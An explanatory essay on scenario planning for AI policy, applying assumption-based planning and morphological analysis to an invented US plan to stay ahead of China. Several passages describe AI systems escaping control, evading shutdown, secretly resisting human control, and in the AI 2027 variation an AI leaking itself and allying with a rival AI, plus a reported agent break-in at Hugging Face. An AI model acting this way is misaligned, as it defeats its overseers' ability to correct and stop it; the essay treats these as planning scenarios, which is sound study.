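# Scenario planning for AI futures when the actors or the assumptions turn out differently

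## What scenario planning is and why AI policy needs it

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write a set of scenarios, each a different account of how events could unfold, and check how a proposed policy would do in each one. Military analysts developed the practice in the 1950s, an oil company made it famous in the 1970s, and governments now use it for problems as different as pandemics and climate change. Researchers have recently applied it to AI, where much policy advice depends on guesses about what other people will do.

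### A policy and the assumptions under it

In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected a call from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow down frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Several of Amodei's rivals backed the call. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and presented the choice as a matter of beating China. His position had barely changed by 19 November. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose global rules on AI in any form, although Washington and Beijing had by then agreed to hold a dialogue on the subject.

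"Do not slow down" is good advice only if China is racing to build the most advanced systems first and a rival state is the main thing Americans have to fear from AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to stating both assumptions in June, when he called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

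Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman consider how US policy might depend on whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Their Foreign Affairs essay also appears as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, defines superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields, and Sullivan and Feldman assume it is achievable and hard to copy. If China is racing, they think the United States might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public money, military-style secrecy, new powers over industry and export controls as tight as officials can enforce. A congressional commission had already asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in November 2024, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. If China is not racing and the other assumptions stay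 the same, the United States probably needs no such mobilisation and can hold back on its own while safety work catches up. That might not last, because Sullivan and Feldman add that China would likely start racing "overnight" if the United States got there first.

Some evidence suggests that China has other priorities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of what Beijing wants. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives found that American firms were adopting these models because they are cheap and good enough. This evidence doesn't prove that China is not racing, because a lab that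 is short of chips can look much like one that has chosen a different goal.

The other assumption can fail even if China races as hard as ever. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If loss of control is the main danger, going faster makes it worse. In Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), a scholar of international relations similarly argues that an unregulated AI industry threatens American security more than a surge in Chinese capabilities would. The scholar also claims that slowing down American AI would slow Chinese AI.

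A US slowdown could also slow Chinese AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind the American frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. On those figures, learning from American labs roughly halves the gap, and slower American progress would give Chinese labs less to learn from. The article concludes that limiting American labs' computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. The numbers are rough because there is little evidence on how much Chinese labs gain by copying. Even so, they point to a further assumption behind "do not slow down", that China would continue at the same speed if America stopped to check its work.

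### Scenarios, forecasts and contingency plans

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, which planners use to test plans rather than to make predictions. A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, which people can later check against the outcome. A contingency plan is a set of instructions for one event that planners have already identified.

China again provides an example, though the details here are invented. "There is a 15% chance that a Chinese lab has the world's most capable model at the end of 2028" is a forecast. A contingency plan would set out which officials meet, and which export rules they tighten, on the day a Chinese lab announces such a model. A scenario might be that in 2027 the Chinese government decides its scarce chips are better used for factories and robots, Chinese labs stop trying to build the most capable models, and American officials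 take two years to believe it. Whether American policy would still work in that situation matters more than whether the scenario comes true.

People confuse scenarios with forecasts, and more detail makes the confusion worse. Readers tend to find a story more likely the more it contains, as Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, explain, when probability works the other way. For any two events A and B,

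P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

so each extra event in a scenario can only lower its chance of happening exactly as written. The detail is there to show how the events would connect and where a policy would break. It is no reason to believe the story.

Scenario planning and forecasting help each other. The AI policy research group Convergence Analysis points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but that most strategies will work in some and fail in others. Scenario planning identifies these two groups of scenarios, which gives forecasters a question worth working on: which group is more likely.

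Forecasts may be all a planner needs when there are many similar past cases to count, as in motor insurance. Scenarios are useful under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Montgomery and Nelson describe two problems with relying on probabilities in that situation. The first is that officials treat small probabilities as zero. Before September 2001, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration had warnings about aircraft as weapons but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. The second is that officials can assign probabilities only to outcomes they have identified, which keeps their attention on problems they have already thought of.

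### From RAND and Shell to the computer

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so he had no past case to study. He wrote out step by step how such a war might start and continue, and used the stories to ask what officials would wish they had prepared.

Writing many scenarios is of little use if nearly all of them share the assumption that most needs testing. About 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, according to Nancy Kanwisher, whom Montgomery and Nelson cite. She considered such an attack highly unlikely and argued that planning around it led the military to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

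Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s the industry mostly expected oil supply to keep growing along with demand. Wack's team examined each exporting country and found none that had both large reserves and a use for more income. The governments with the most oil could not spend what they already earned, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Shell's managers saw scenarios built on this reasoning in 1972, and in the autumn of 1973 the exporters cut supply and prices rose sharply. Wack wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 1985 that the hard part had been changing the managers' picture of how their business worked.

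The field then divided. Some planners kept Wack's approach, in which a group writes a few stories that busy managers can remember and argue about. Starting in the 1990s, researchers at RAND, including Steven Bankes and Robert Lempert, instead built computer models of policy problems, ran them many times with different assumptions, and searched the results for the conditions under which a policy fails.

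AI researchers now develop scenarios both by reasoning through them and with software, because the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Two uncertain factors with three possible values each give nine scenarios, few enough for a person to consider each one. Convergence Analysis puts the limit of this kind of reasoning at around four to six factors. A study it reviews, by Kilian and colleagues, listed 14 factors with 47 values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts on each factor and used software to find the four scenarios that best matched the clusters in the answers. This leaves far fewer scenarios to read, but the four can be no better than the expert forecasts they are based on.

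### Why one forecast cannot carry an AI plan

Predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive are a fair test of how good those forecasts are, because experts have put more effort into this question than into most others about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers a standing panel of AI experts gave in April and May 2026. The survey set a high bar for AGI, defining it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

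The experts' median year for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A government that plans for 2050 has therefore picked one year from a 26-year range, and the experts gave even odds that the true date lies outside that range. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is urgent if AGI arrives in 2039, but if it arrives in 2065, negotiators have time to try again after a failed attempt.

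The 26 years seem mostly to reflect the uncertainty within a typical expert's answer, but the experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, found that each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation. Collecting more opinions will not reduce either by much. The expectations of many AI company leaders fall well outside the panel's middle range. They expect models to keep improving at a predictable rate as they get bigger, and Segal writes that, if they are right, superintelligence could be three to five years away.

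Experts have had trouble with short-range forecasts too. The institute asked its panel to forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, a measure that the research organisation METR publishes. Length here means the hours a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR posted a result of 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had already happened, with over seven months of the year left.

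Forecasters also change their minds, as they should. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A policy based on their estimates would have needed rewriting twice in about a year. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours reviewed the forecasts of five groups of experts and found none of them especially reliable. It concluded that they neither rule out AGI arriving soon nor establish that it will.

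Forecasting is still useful. The panel's answers are good evidence that it is risky to rely on a plan that works only if AGI arrives in 2030, or only if it arrives after 2060. But policymakers could know the correct date and still not know whether Beijing is racing or who will misuse the technology first.

### Two kinds of surprise

A plan can go wrong because an actor everybody was watching behaves differently than expected. An actor here is anyone or anything whose choices shape the outcome, including states, companies and AI agents. Shell's rivals knew who the oil exporters were but misjudged what those governments wanted. It would be a similar surprise if China turned out not to be racing.

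A plan can also go wrong because it omits the decisive actor. In an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as America's AI competitors. The interview also covered the arrest of an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company conference room, and Clayton did not say that any state was behind it. He also warned about commercial spying and the misuse of open models, so his concerns extend beyond those four governments. But a planner who started from his list of competitors would test policies only against those countries and overlook the threat from an insider.

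When a known actor might behave differently, planners can change that actor's behaviour in their existing scenarios, as Sullivan and Feldman do when they switch China from racing to not racing. They can't do this for an actor the scenarios leave out. Sullivan and Feldman's framework covers only China's strategy, and they say it "would need to adjust" if others emerged at the frontier. A policy could pass in all eight of their worlds and still fail against a criminal group or a swarm of runaway agents, and the results wouldn't show it. Planners therefore have to look for missing actors separately before they trust any result.

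Planners therefore start by identifying the plan's assumptions about who matters and what they will do. They vary those assumptions and add actors that the plan left out to produce a set of scenarios. They then test the policy and competing policies in each scenario to see which hold up. Last, they decide which observable events would show that an assumption is failing, and assign someone to watch for them. For "do not slow down", one such event might be a large Chinese lab moving its best chips from training new models to running existing ones.

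## Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Planners rarely write down all their assumptions, so someone has to infer them from the plan. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for this purpose while helping the US Army decide how it should fight up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into the future, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. Dewar's team started from the Army's existing plan and asked what would have to be true for it to be a good one.

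Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the method into five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions.
2. Find the ones that plausible events could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are observable events that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption failing anyway.

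Planners can take the last three steps in any order, but they can set signposts and hedges only for assumptions they have listed. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book on the same method, keeps the five steps but calls the important assumptions "load-bearing".

### A plan to stay ahead of China

An invented plan shows how the first two steps work. Suppose an American administration adopts this policy until the end of 2029:

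> China will try to build the most capable AI before we do, and we must keep our lead. Export controls on advanced chips will hold Chinese laboratories back, although Beijing will object. Our laboratories must keep their models away from foreign spies. The government will approve new data centres quickly and postpone any safety rules that would slow development.

The stay-ahead plan consists of export controls, secured laboratories and fast development. It sounds like a description of the world followed by some sensible measures, and most of its assumptions are easy to miss.

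Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), a summary of the book, recommends searching a plan for the words "will" and "must", which is an easy way to start. Planners often use "will" to state a prediction as if it were a fact, and "must" when they believe their organisation is able to do something. Here the search finds the assumptions that China is racing, that a lack of chips is what holds Chinese laboratories back, that Beijing will object, and that American laboratories can keep spies out. It also turns up a false alarm, because "the government will approve new data centres" is a decision rather than a prediction.

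Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans. They deliberately leave out whether the assertion is true, which doesn't matter at this stage. They point out that "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" looks like a fact, but somebody arrived at the number by indirect means. They most want to find judgements that an organisation has started to treat as facts.

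Many of these assumptions are never stated. In a clear plan, every action follows from a belief about the world, as in "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that." The analyst looks for actions with no stated reason and works out what belief would justify them. Choices are more useful for this than aspirations. No army would choose to train bad soldiers, so a promise to train excellent ones reveals little. But an army that prefers attack to defence must believe something about future wars that gives attackers an advantage.

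Postponing safety rules is one such choice. It makes sense if developers can keep control of their systems without the rules, or if falling behind China would be worse than losing control. Protecting laboratories only against foreign spies is another. A government that feared its own laboratory staff or AI agents would protect against them too. So the plan rests on two more unwritten assumptions: that developers can keep control at full speed, and that a rival state is the main threat.

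A plan's unwritten assumptions can be the important ones. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft Army concept for future warfare, 15 stated in the documents and eight unstated. Among the examples they published, only the unstated ones would arguably have forced a significant change if they had been wrong. They identified the assumptions by reading the documents and interviewing the drafters, and they also recommend checking speeches, testimony and earlier studies. Dewar adds that it helps to show the finished list to a newcomer with the note, "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." Newcomers tend to notice assumptions that everyone else found too obvious to write down.

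Dewar recalls that in late 2000 his consulting team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume the economic boom would continue. The planner was taken aback but agreed to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. The story is good evidence that planners can overlook a very large assumption, but weaker evidence that finding it late helps them much.

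### Other ways to find what planners leave out

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA handbook, describes four steps: analysts write out their current judgement, list every premise that must be true for it to hold, challenge each one, and keep only those the judgement can't do without. The primer's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper, when an explicit check could have stopped investigators from narrowing their profile of the suspect too early. Beebe and Pherson, as cited in IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, recommend bringing in outsiders and sorting the premises into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

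The check tests a judgement about the world, whereas Dewar's method tests a plan. The stay-ahead plan's first sentence, that China is racing, probably came from an intelligence assessment. If analysts had already checked that claim, the planners would know how much evidence supported it, but they would still have to work out which parts of the plan depended on it.

*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues at Oxford, uses the term "ghost scenario" for the future that an organisation's leaders already expect, often without having said so. Planners state this expectation explicitly, then write scenarios that contradict it. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, they interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that all of them agreed the business held, then worked with the management team to pick three or four. At Unum, a British insurer,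 the strategy team looked for assumptions in existing documents and a survey of executives. Workshop groups there received cards with opposite claims, such as AI creating skilled jobs and AI destroying jobs, and had to work out a chain of events leading to a particular future.

Fazer first asked what it would do if sales or margins fell sharply, but found these questions too focused on itself. The ghost scenario led it to ask what could happen to its raw materials. Managers who had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions began to consider how a changing climate would affect their crops. The account is friendly to the companies it describes, since two of its four authors work at them.

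Interviews with officials might reveal assumptions that the stay-ahead plan doesn't state, such as an expectation that American companies will build as fast as the rules allow. That was easier to assume before Amodei called for a slowdown.

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and repeatedly asking "what happens next?" The writer should also ask whether each actor is doing the best it can for itself, given what the others are doing. For example, two countries that sign a pause on AI development may each still want to get ahead, so the writer has to explain why neither cheats. One reader objected in the comments that this works badly for leaders who act on impulse, and gave Trump's tariffs as an example. The article does allow actors to behave irrationally,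 as long as the writer explains why.

The project's best example is a mistake in its own draft scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying it, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they thought governments should do now. Searching the draft for "will" and "must" would probably not have caught this mistake, because the problem was the order of events.

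The same test reveals a gap in the stay-ahead plan. The article quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do if it built AGI first and China, a year away from its own, declared an emergency in response. The US could sabotage the Chinese programme, license the technology to China, or just enjoy a year of fast growth. The plan doesn't specify which, so it assumes that a lead will make the country safe whatever the government does with it.

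The AI Futures Project treats such a story as a minimum standard, since a good policy also has to work in other plausible futures.

### Choosing the assumptions that matter

A thorough search can turn up dozens or even hundreds of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues sort them with two tests. The first is to negate an assumption and ask whether the plan would change significantly. If it would, the assumption is load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces and had spent a great deal of money preparing to, but its concept of operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so that assumption was not load-bearing. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the concept would be in serious trouble without them.

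The second test is whether a plausible event could break the assumption before the plan ends. The test needs an end date because every assumption fails eventually. To find such events, the RAND team asked 16 colleagues, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the Army was now for. Each question revealed a change that an expert considered possible and important. One question was whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons and propulsion. The team matched it with the assumption that long-range weapons would work. For the stay-ahead plan, somebody waking at the end of 2029 might ask, "Did an AI system cause the worst security incident of the past three years?"

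"Plausible" is a deliberately low bar. Marshall (2011), in *The Joker Is Wild*, proposes that military planners rate how likely each assumption is to be correct and how much damage its failure would do. Rating likelihood helps a staff with little time, but it can remove the surprises that planners most need to consider. For example, the Army's plans once relied on keeping large forces in Europe. A Soviet victory, an unfriendly host government or American public opinion, among other things, could have ended that. It ended because the Soviet threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues say planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause. Dewar and colleagues accept using probability to shorten a list that is far too long, provided the organisation's leaders take part in the decision.

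The table applies both tests to the stay-ahead plan. An assumption's load is high if the government would have to abandon, reverse or redirect a main part of the plan if the assumption failed, medium if the government would have to repair a main part, and low if it would not have to change anything. Vulnerability is high if a plausible event could break the assumption by the end of 2029 and some evidence already points that way, medium if the event is plausible but the evidence is thin, and low if no plausible event would break the assumption by then. These ratings are illustrative judgements.

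| Assumption | What the government would do if it failed | Load | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable AI brings military and economic power | Give up the goal of staying ahead | High | Low |
| China is racing to build the most capable AI | Slow down where safety work needs time | High | High |
| A shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese laboratories back | Drop or redesign the export controls | High | Medium |
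| Countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools keep enforcing the controls | Offer them more, or press them harder | Medium | Medium |
| American laboratories can keep foreign spies from taking their models | Stop building models that a rival could steal | High | High |
| American companies build as fast as the rules allow | Pay companies to go faster | Medium | High |
| A lead makes the country safe | Decide what the lead is for, or negotiate while it lasts | High | Medium |
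| A rival state is the main threat | Redirect security work towards insiders, criminals or AI agents | High | High |
| Developers can keep control of their systems at full speed | Bring in safety rules and slow down | High | High |
| Beijing objects to the controls | Nothing | Low | Medium |

Several of these ratings depend on the plan's end date. Three years may be too short for China to make substitutes for the foreign chips it lacks, but over ten years the assumption about chips would be highly vulnerable. By contrast, the assumption that developers can keep control already looks weak after the Hugging Face break-in.

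Four assumptions score high on both tests. The one about foreign spies is partly a claim about how well the plan will work, and Iley and Bil note in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions* that Dewar's method is not meant for claims of that kind. A government can also learn a lot about laboratory security now by hiring people to break in. The other three assumptions deserve scenarios because a government can't test now what Beijing will want in 2028, who will carry out the next serious attack, or whether developers will be able to control systems that don't exist yet.

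### Where the method breaks down

Assumption-based planning works best on a detailed written plan. Dewar and colleagues found it harder to work from an organisation's current activities, which are often a mixture of old plans and improvised changes. They also found that a tentative plan, or one with no limit on resources, reveals less because it contains few hard trade-offs. AI policy has this problem when a strategy promises speed, safety and security without ranking them, or offers only a statement like "Whoever wins AI, wins", which gives an analyst even fewer choices to work backwards from.

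The method also finds only assumptions that someone in the process can put into words. The sleeping exercise drew only on people working at RAND, and even a more varied group would have had blind spots. Dewar and colleagues suggest repeating the process, because the list of assumptions grows with each planning cycle. A three-year AI plan may get only one or two cycles, so it is more important to bring in outsiders at the start.

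Planners leave some assumptions off the list even though everyone recognises them. The Army's draft concept, for example, assumed that the United States would still have a separate Army 15 years later. Dewar and colleagues call such assumptions "suppressed". They take no position on whether an organisation should discuss them openly, but they recommend reviewing them from time to time, in private if necessary. "China is racing" could become a suppressed assumption in an administration whose president has used it to justify his AI policy.

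Officials can also keep relying on an assumption after accepting that it is doubtful. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) describes her time on a team whose job was to challenge plans at US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. In 2013 her team disputed two assumptions in the command's plans, that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but struggled to put them into formal plans, because nobody had ordered them to and nothing required them to tell the commander. Afghan forces collapsed in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Gerber proposes requiring planners to present such challenges to commanders and to record their reasons for setting any aside. US intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for their own reports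 since 2015.

Finally, Dewar's method treats assumptions as failing one at a time, a weakness Ian Alexander criticizes in Scenario Plus' *Book Review*. He points out that serious accidents in well-protected systems now need five or more causes. Wars can go wrong in the same way. Germany's Schlieffen Plan of the First World War relied on Britain staying out and on France falling within six weeks, as Marshall recounts, and both assumptions failed. In the stay-ahead plan, Chinese leaders might stop racing because they had seen AI systems escape their developers' control. Two of the three assumptions chosen for scenarios would then fail together, and a government that had prepared for each failure separately might still have no policy for both at once.

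## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain assumptions

Three assumptions of the stay-ahead plan need scenarios: China is racing to build the most capable AI, a rival state is the main threat, and developers can keep control of their systems while developing them at full speed. Planners can build a set of scenarios from such assumptions by crossing two factors in a grid, listing every combination of many factors and cutting the list down, or keeping one story and changing part of it.

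### The two-by-two matrix

The simplest sets vary a single factor. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, wrote three scenarios that differ in when AGI arrives, and Anthropic compares futures in which making AI safe proves easy, hard or impossible. Convergence Analysis describes both sets, along with a common method in which planners choose two important and uncertain factors, pick two extreme outcomes for each, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations.

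Considering factors together, such as when AGI arrives and how hard safety is, can change which future looks best. Someone worried about AI would probably rather have 20 years to prepare for AGI than five. But Convergence Analysis points out that if safety proves easy, the same person might want AGI sooner, because it would probably do more good than harm.

Here is a matrix for the first two assumptions of the stay-ahead plan:

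| | A rival state is the main threat | Someone or something else is the main threat |
|---|---|---|
| China is racing | This is the future the plan expects. | The plan keeps out foreign spies but does little about criminals, insiders or runaway AI agents. |
| China is not racing | The hurry loses its main purpose, but laboratories still need protection from foreign spies. | Neither the hurry nor the focus on foreign spies makes much sense. |

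The bottom-left box is easy to overlook. A Chinese government that didn't want to lead in AI could still steal American models, and so could the Russian government.

The matrix has no room for the third assumption, so developers will probably keep control in all four stories. Adding it would double the number of scenarios to eight, as many as Sullivan and Feldman use. The right-hand column is also too broad, because it groups insiders, criminals and AI agents, and each calls for different defences. Extremes work well for a quantity such as the speed of progress, but these actors can't be ordered on a scale.

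The matrix also makes the two assumptions look independent, although a single event, such as AI systems escaping control, could break both at once.

### Listing the combinations

General morphological analysis can handle more factors, and their outcomes don't have to fall on a scale. Planners list the factors and the possible outcomes of each. They compare the outcomes in pairs, rule out pairs that cannot occur together, and choose a few scenarios from the remaining combinations.

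For the stay-ahead plan, Beijing's first priority might be leading in AI, using AI in industry, or avoiding loss of control. The main threat might be a rival state, a criminal group, an insider, or runaway AI agents. Developers either keep control of their systems or lose it. These assumptions give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations.

Planners can cross out the combinations in which developers keep control but runaway agents are the main threat, because those two assumptions contradict each other. There are three, one for each Chinese priority, which leaves 21. Planners can keep the combinations in which the Chinese government mainly fears loss of control but a rival state is the main threat. These are surprising but not contradictory, because the government might steal American models to find out how dangerous they are, or the rival state might not be China.

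Comparing pairs saves no work in a design this small, which has 26 pairs and only 24 combinations. It saves a great deal in larger ones. With k factors and m outcomes for each,

combinations = m^k

pairs = m² × k(k − 1)/2

Six factors with five outcomes each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of outcomes from different factors. Ruling out one pair removes 625 combinations, so ruling one out by mistake can discard many plausible scenarios.

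Without a way to shorten the list of combinations, researchers may have to give up on analyzing combinations altogether. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would work in different AI futures, using five factors with 486 combinations. They ended up judging the law against each factor separately. Convergence Analysis notes that this hides any effect two factors have only when they occur together.

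### The UK government's two sets

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and civil servants on science, combined morphological analysis with workshops to build its AI scenarios. It wrote the first set quickly in 2023, before that November's AI Safety Summit, and consulted more than 70 experts. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), staff started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: the capability of AI systems, access to them, their safety, how much people use them, and global cooperation.

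Each factor had two extreme outcomes. Access, for example, ran from a few large technology companies controlling AI to many small developers and open-source models. Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The staff tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. The Government Office for Science admits that using only extremes was unrealistic. It restored the detail at the end, when it wrote a full narrative for each scenario. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor.

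None of the five scenarios scored above 3 on global cooperation. The office left out new UK policies so that officials could test their own, and most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would need government action. It therefore excluded largely benign futures and described the benefits of a positive future separately.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, revises the earlier set. It treats job losses and use, now called adoption, as separate factors, bringing the total to six, and gives each factor a five-point scale. Combining only the two ends of each scale would give 2^6 = 64 combinations, and using all five points gives 5^6 = 15,625.

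The scores seem to describe scenarios that mostly existed already, and nobody seems to have searched those 15,625 combinations for the best five. The Government Office for Science states that it used the same methodology as before, but its account of the revision mentions no new round of elimination and no new vote. It reviewed the old factors, rewrote the evidence and updated the old scenarios. Four of the five scenarios continue themes from 2023, and one of those four merges two of the old scenarios. The fifth, Augmented Growth, is new, and the office added it to balance risks with opportunities.

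| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but even a capability score of 1 means systems well beyond those of 2026. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little autonomy and cyber defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones. States and criminal groups use AI to run weeks-long cyber campaigns, and AI systems occasionally escape their operators' control and evade shutdown.

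AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in the next two scenarios. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions, many new jobs appear, and allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, unemployment rises to recession levels, and most of the profits leave the UK. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029. The United States and China are in an arms race, officials dismiss safety warnings, and the leading AI system secretly works to resist human control.

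### Changing part of a story

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a binding safety agreement includes the United States, the EU and China. The nine questions give 2^9 = 512 combinations. The Centre discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten branching stories, which it revised with the help of 20 outside experts.

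The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. It introduces them with just two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate development. A two-by-two matrix can therefore help guide readers through scenarios that came from a much larger design.

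A scenario with two endings has one opening and splits at a particular event. In Plateau, a fictional company bets everything on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but cheap and useful AI spreads slowly and society has time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, a research group removes the model's safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. Because both endings follow from the same opening, readers can see how much depends on the training run.

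AI 2027 is the AI Futures Project's story of how superhuman AI might arrive. One American company dominates, and in one of the endings it shuts down its best system, Agent-4, after discovering that Agent-4 is working against the company. The two main changes in a variation from early 2026, written with the project's team, are that the company has two American competitors only a month behind and that Agent-4 fights back.

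Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, forms an alliance with China's leading AI, and then leaks itself to the world. More than a dozen governments start running it because they fear American dominance more than they fear the AI. The story ends with the AIs dividing space among themselves. The writers kept the original dates, although 2027 was not their median forecast, because changing too much at once would have made the results harder to interpret.

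The effects of even two changes are hard to separate. The variation changes both assumptions at once, leaving two of the four combinations without a scenario. Without a story in which Agent-4 resists but its maker has no close competitors, a reader can't tell how much the competition mattered. The writers also made safety slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. A planner with limited time learns more by changing one assumption first and then changing a second as well.

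Changing one assumption at a time is the easiest way to start from the stay-ahead plan, because the plan already contains a story. Planners could keep everything the same except that Beijing stops racing, follow the consequences to 2029, and then do the same with runaway agents. But they would inherit the original story's other assumptions.

### Surprises that the selection removes

When a method produces hundreds of combinations, planners have to discard nearly all of them. If they discard the implausible ones, they may lose the surprises they were looking for. In 1970, Shell's managers would probably have thought it implausible that oil exporters would choose to sell less oil.

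The Centre for Future Generations published several of its reasons for excluding combinations, so they can be checked. It excluded any arms race between the United States and China in which AI systems could not yet speed up AI research at least threefold. It argued that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without such rapid gains. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Yet the congressional commission requested a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, when AI still did little of the research. Although this was only a request, it suggests that expectations could be enough to start an arms race.

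The centre also ruled out scenarios in which, without an international agreement, one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Those two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American. But as the centre words them, both hold if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, so the rule also excludes a large Chinese lead, which the stay-ahead plan is meant to prevent.

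The Centre for Future Generations also left out a scenario in which powerful open-weight models are not misused on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The set is a poor test of a ban on open models because it omits the future in which a ban would do the most harm. One ending of the Plateau scenario includes mostly harmless open models, but only because AI progress has stalled.

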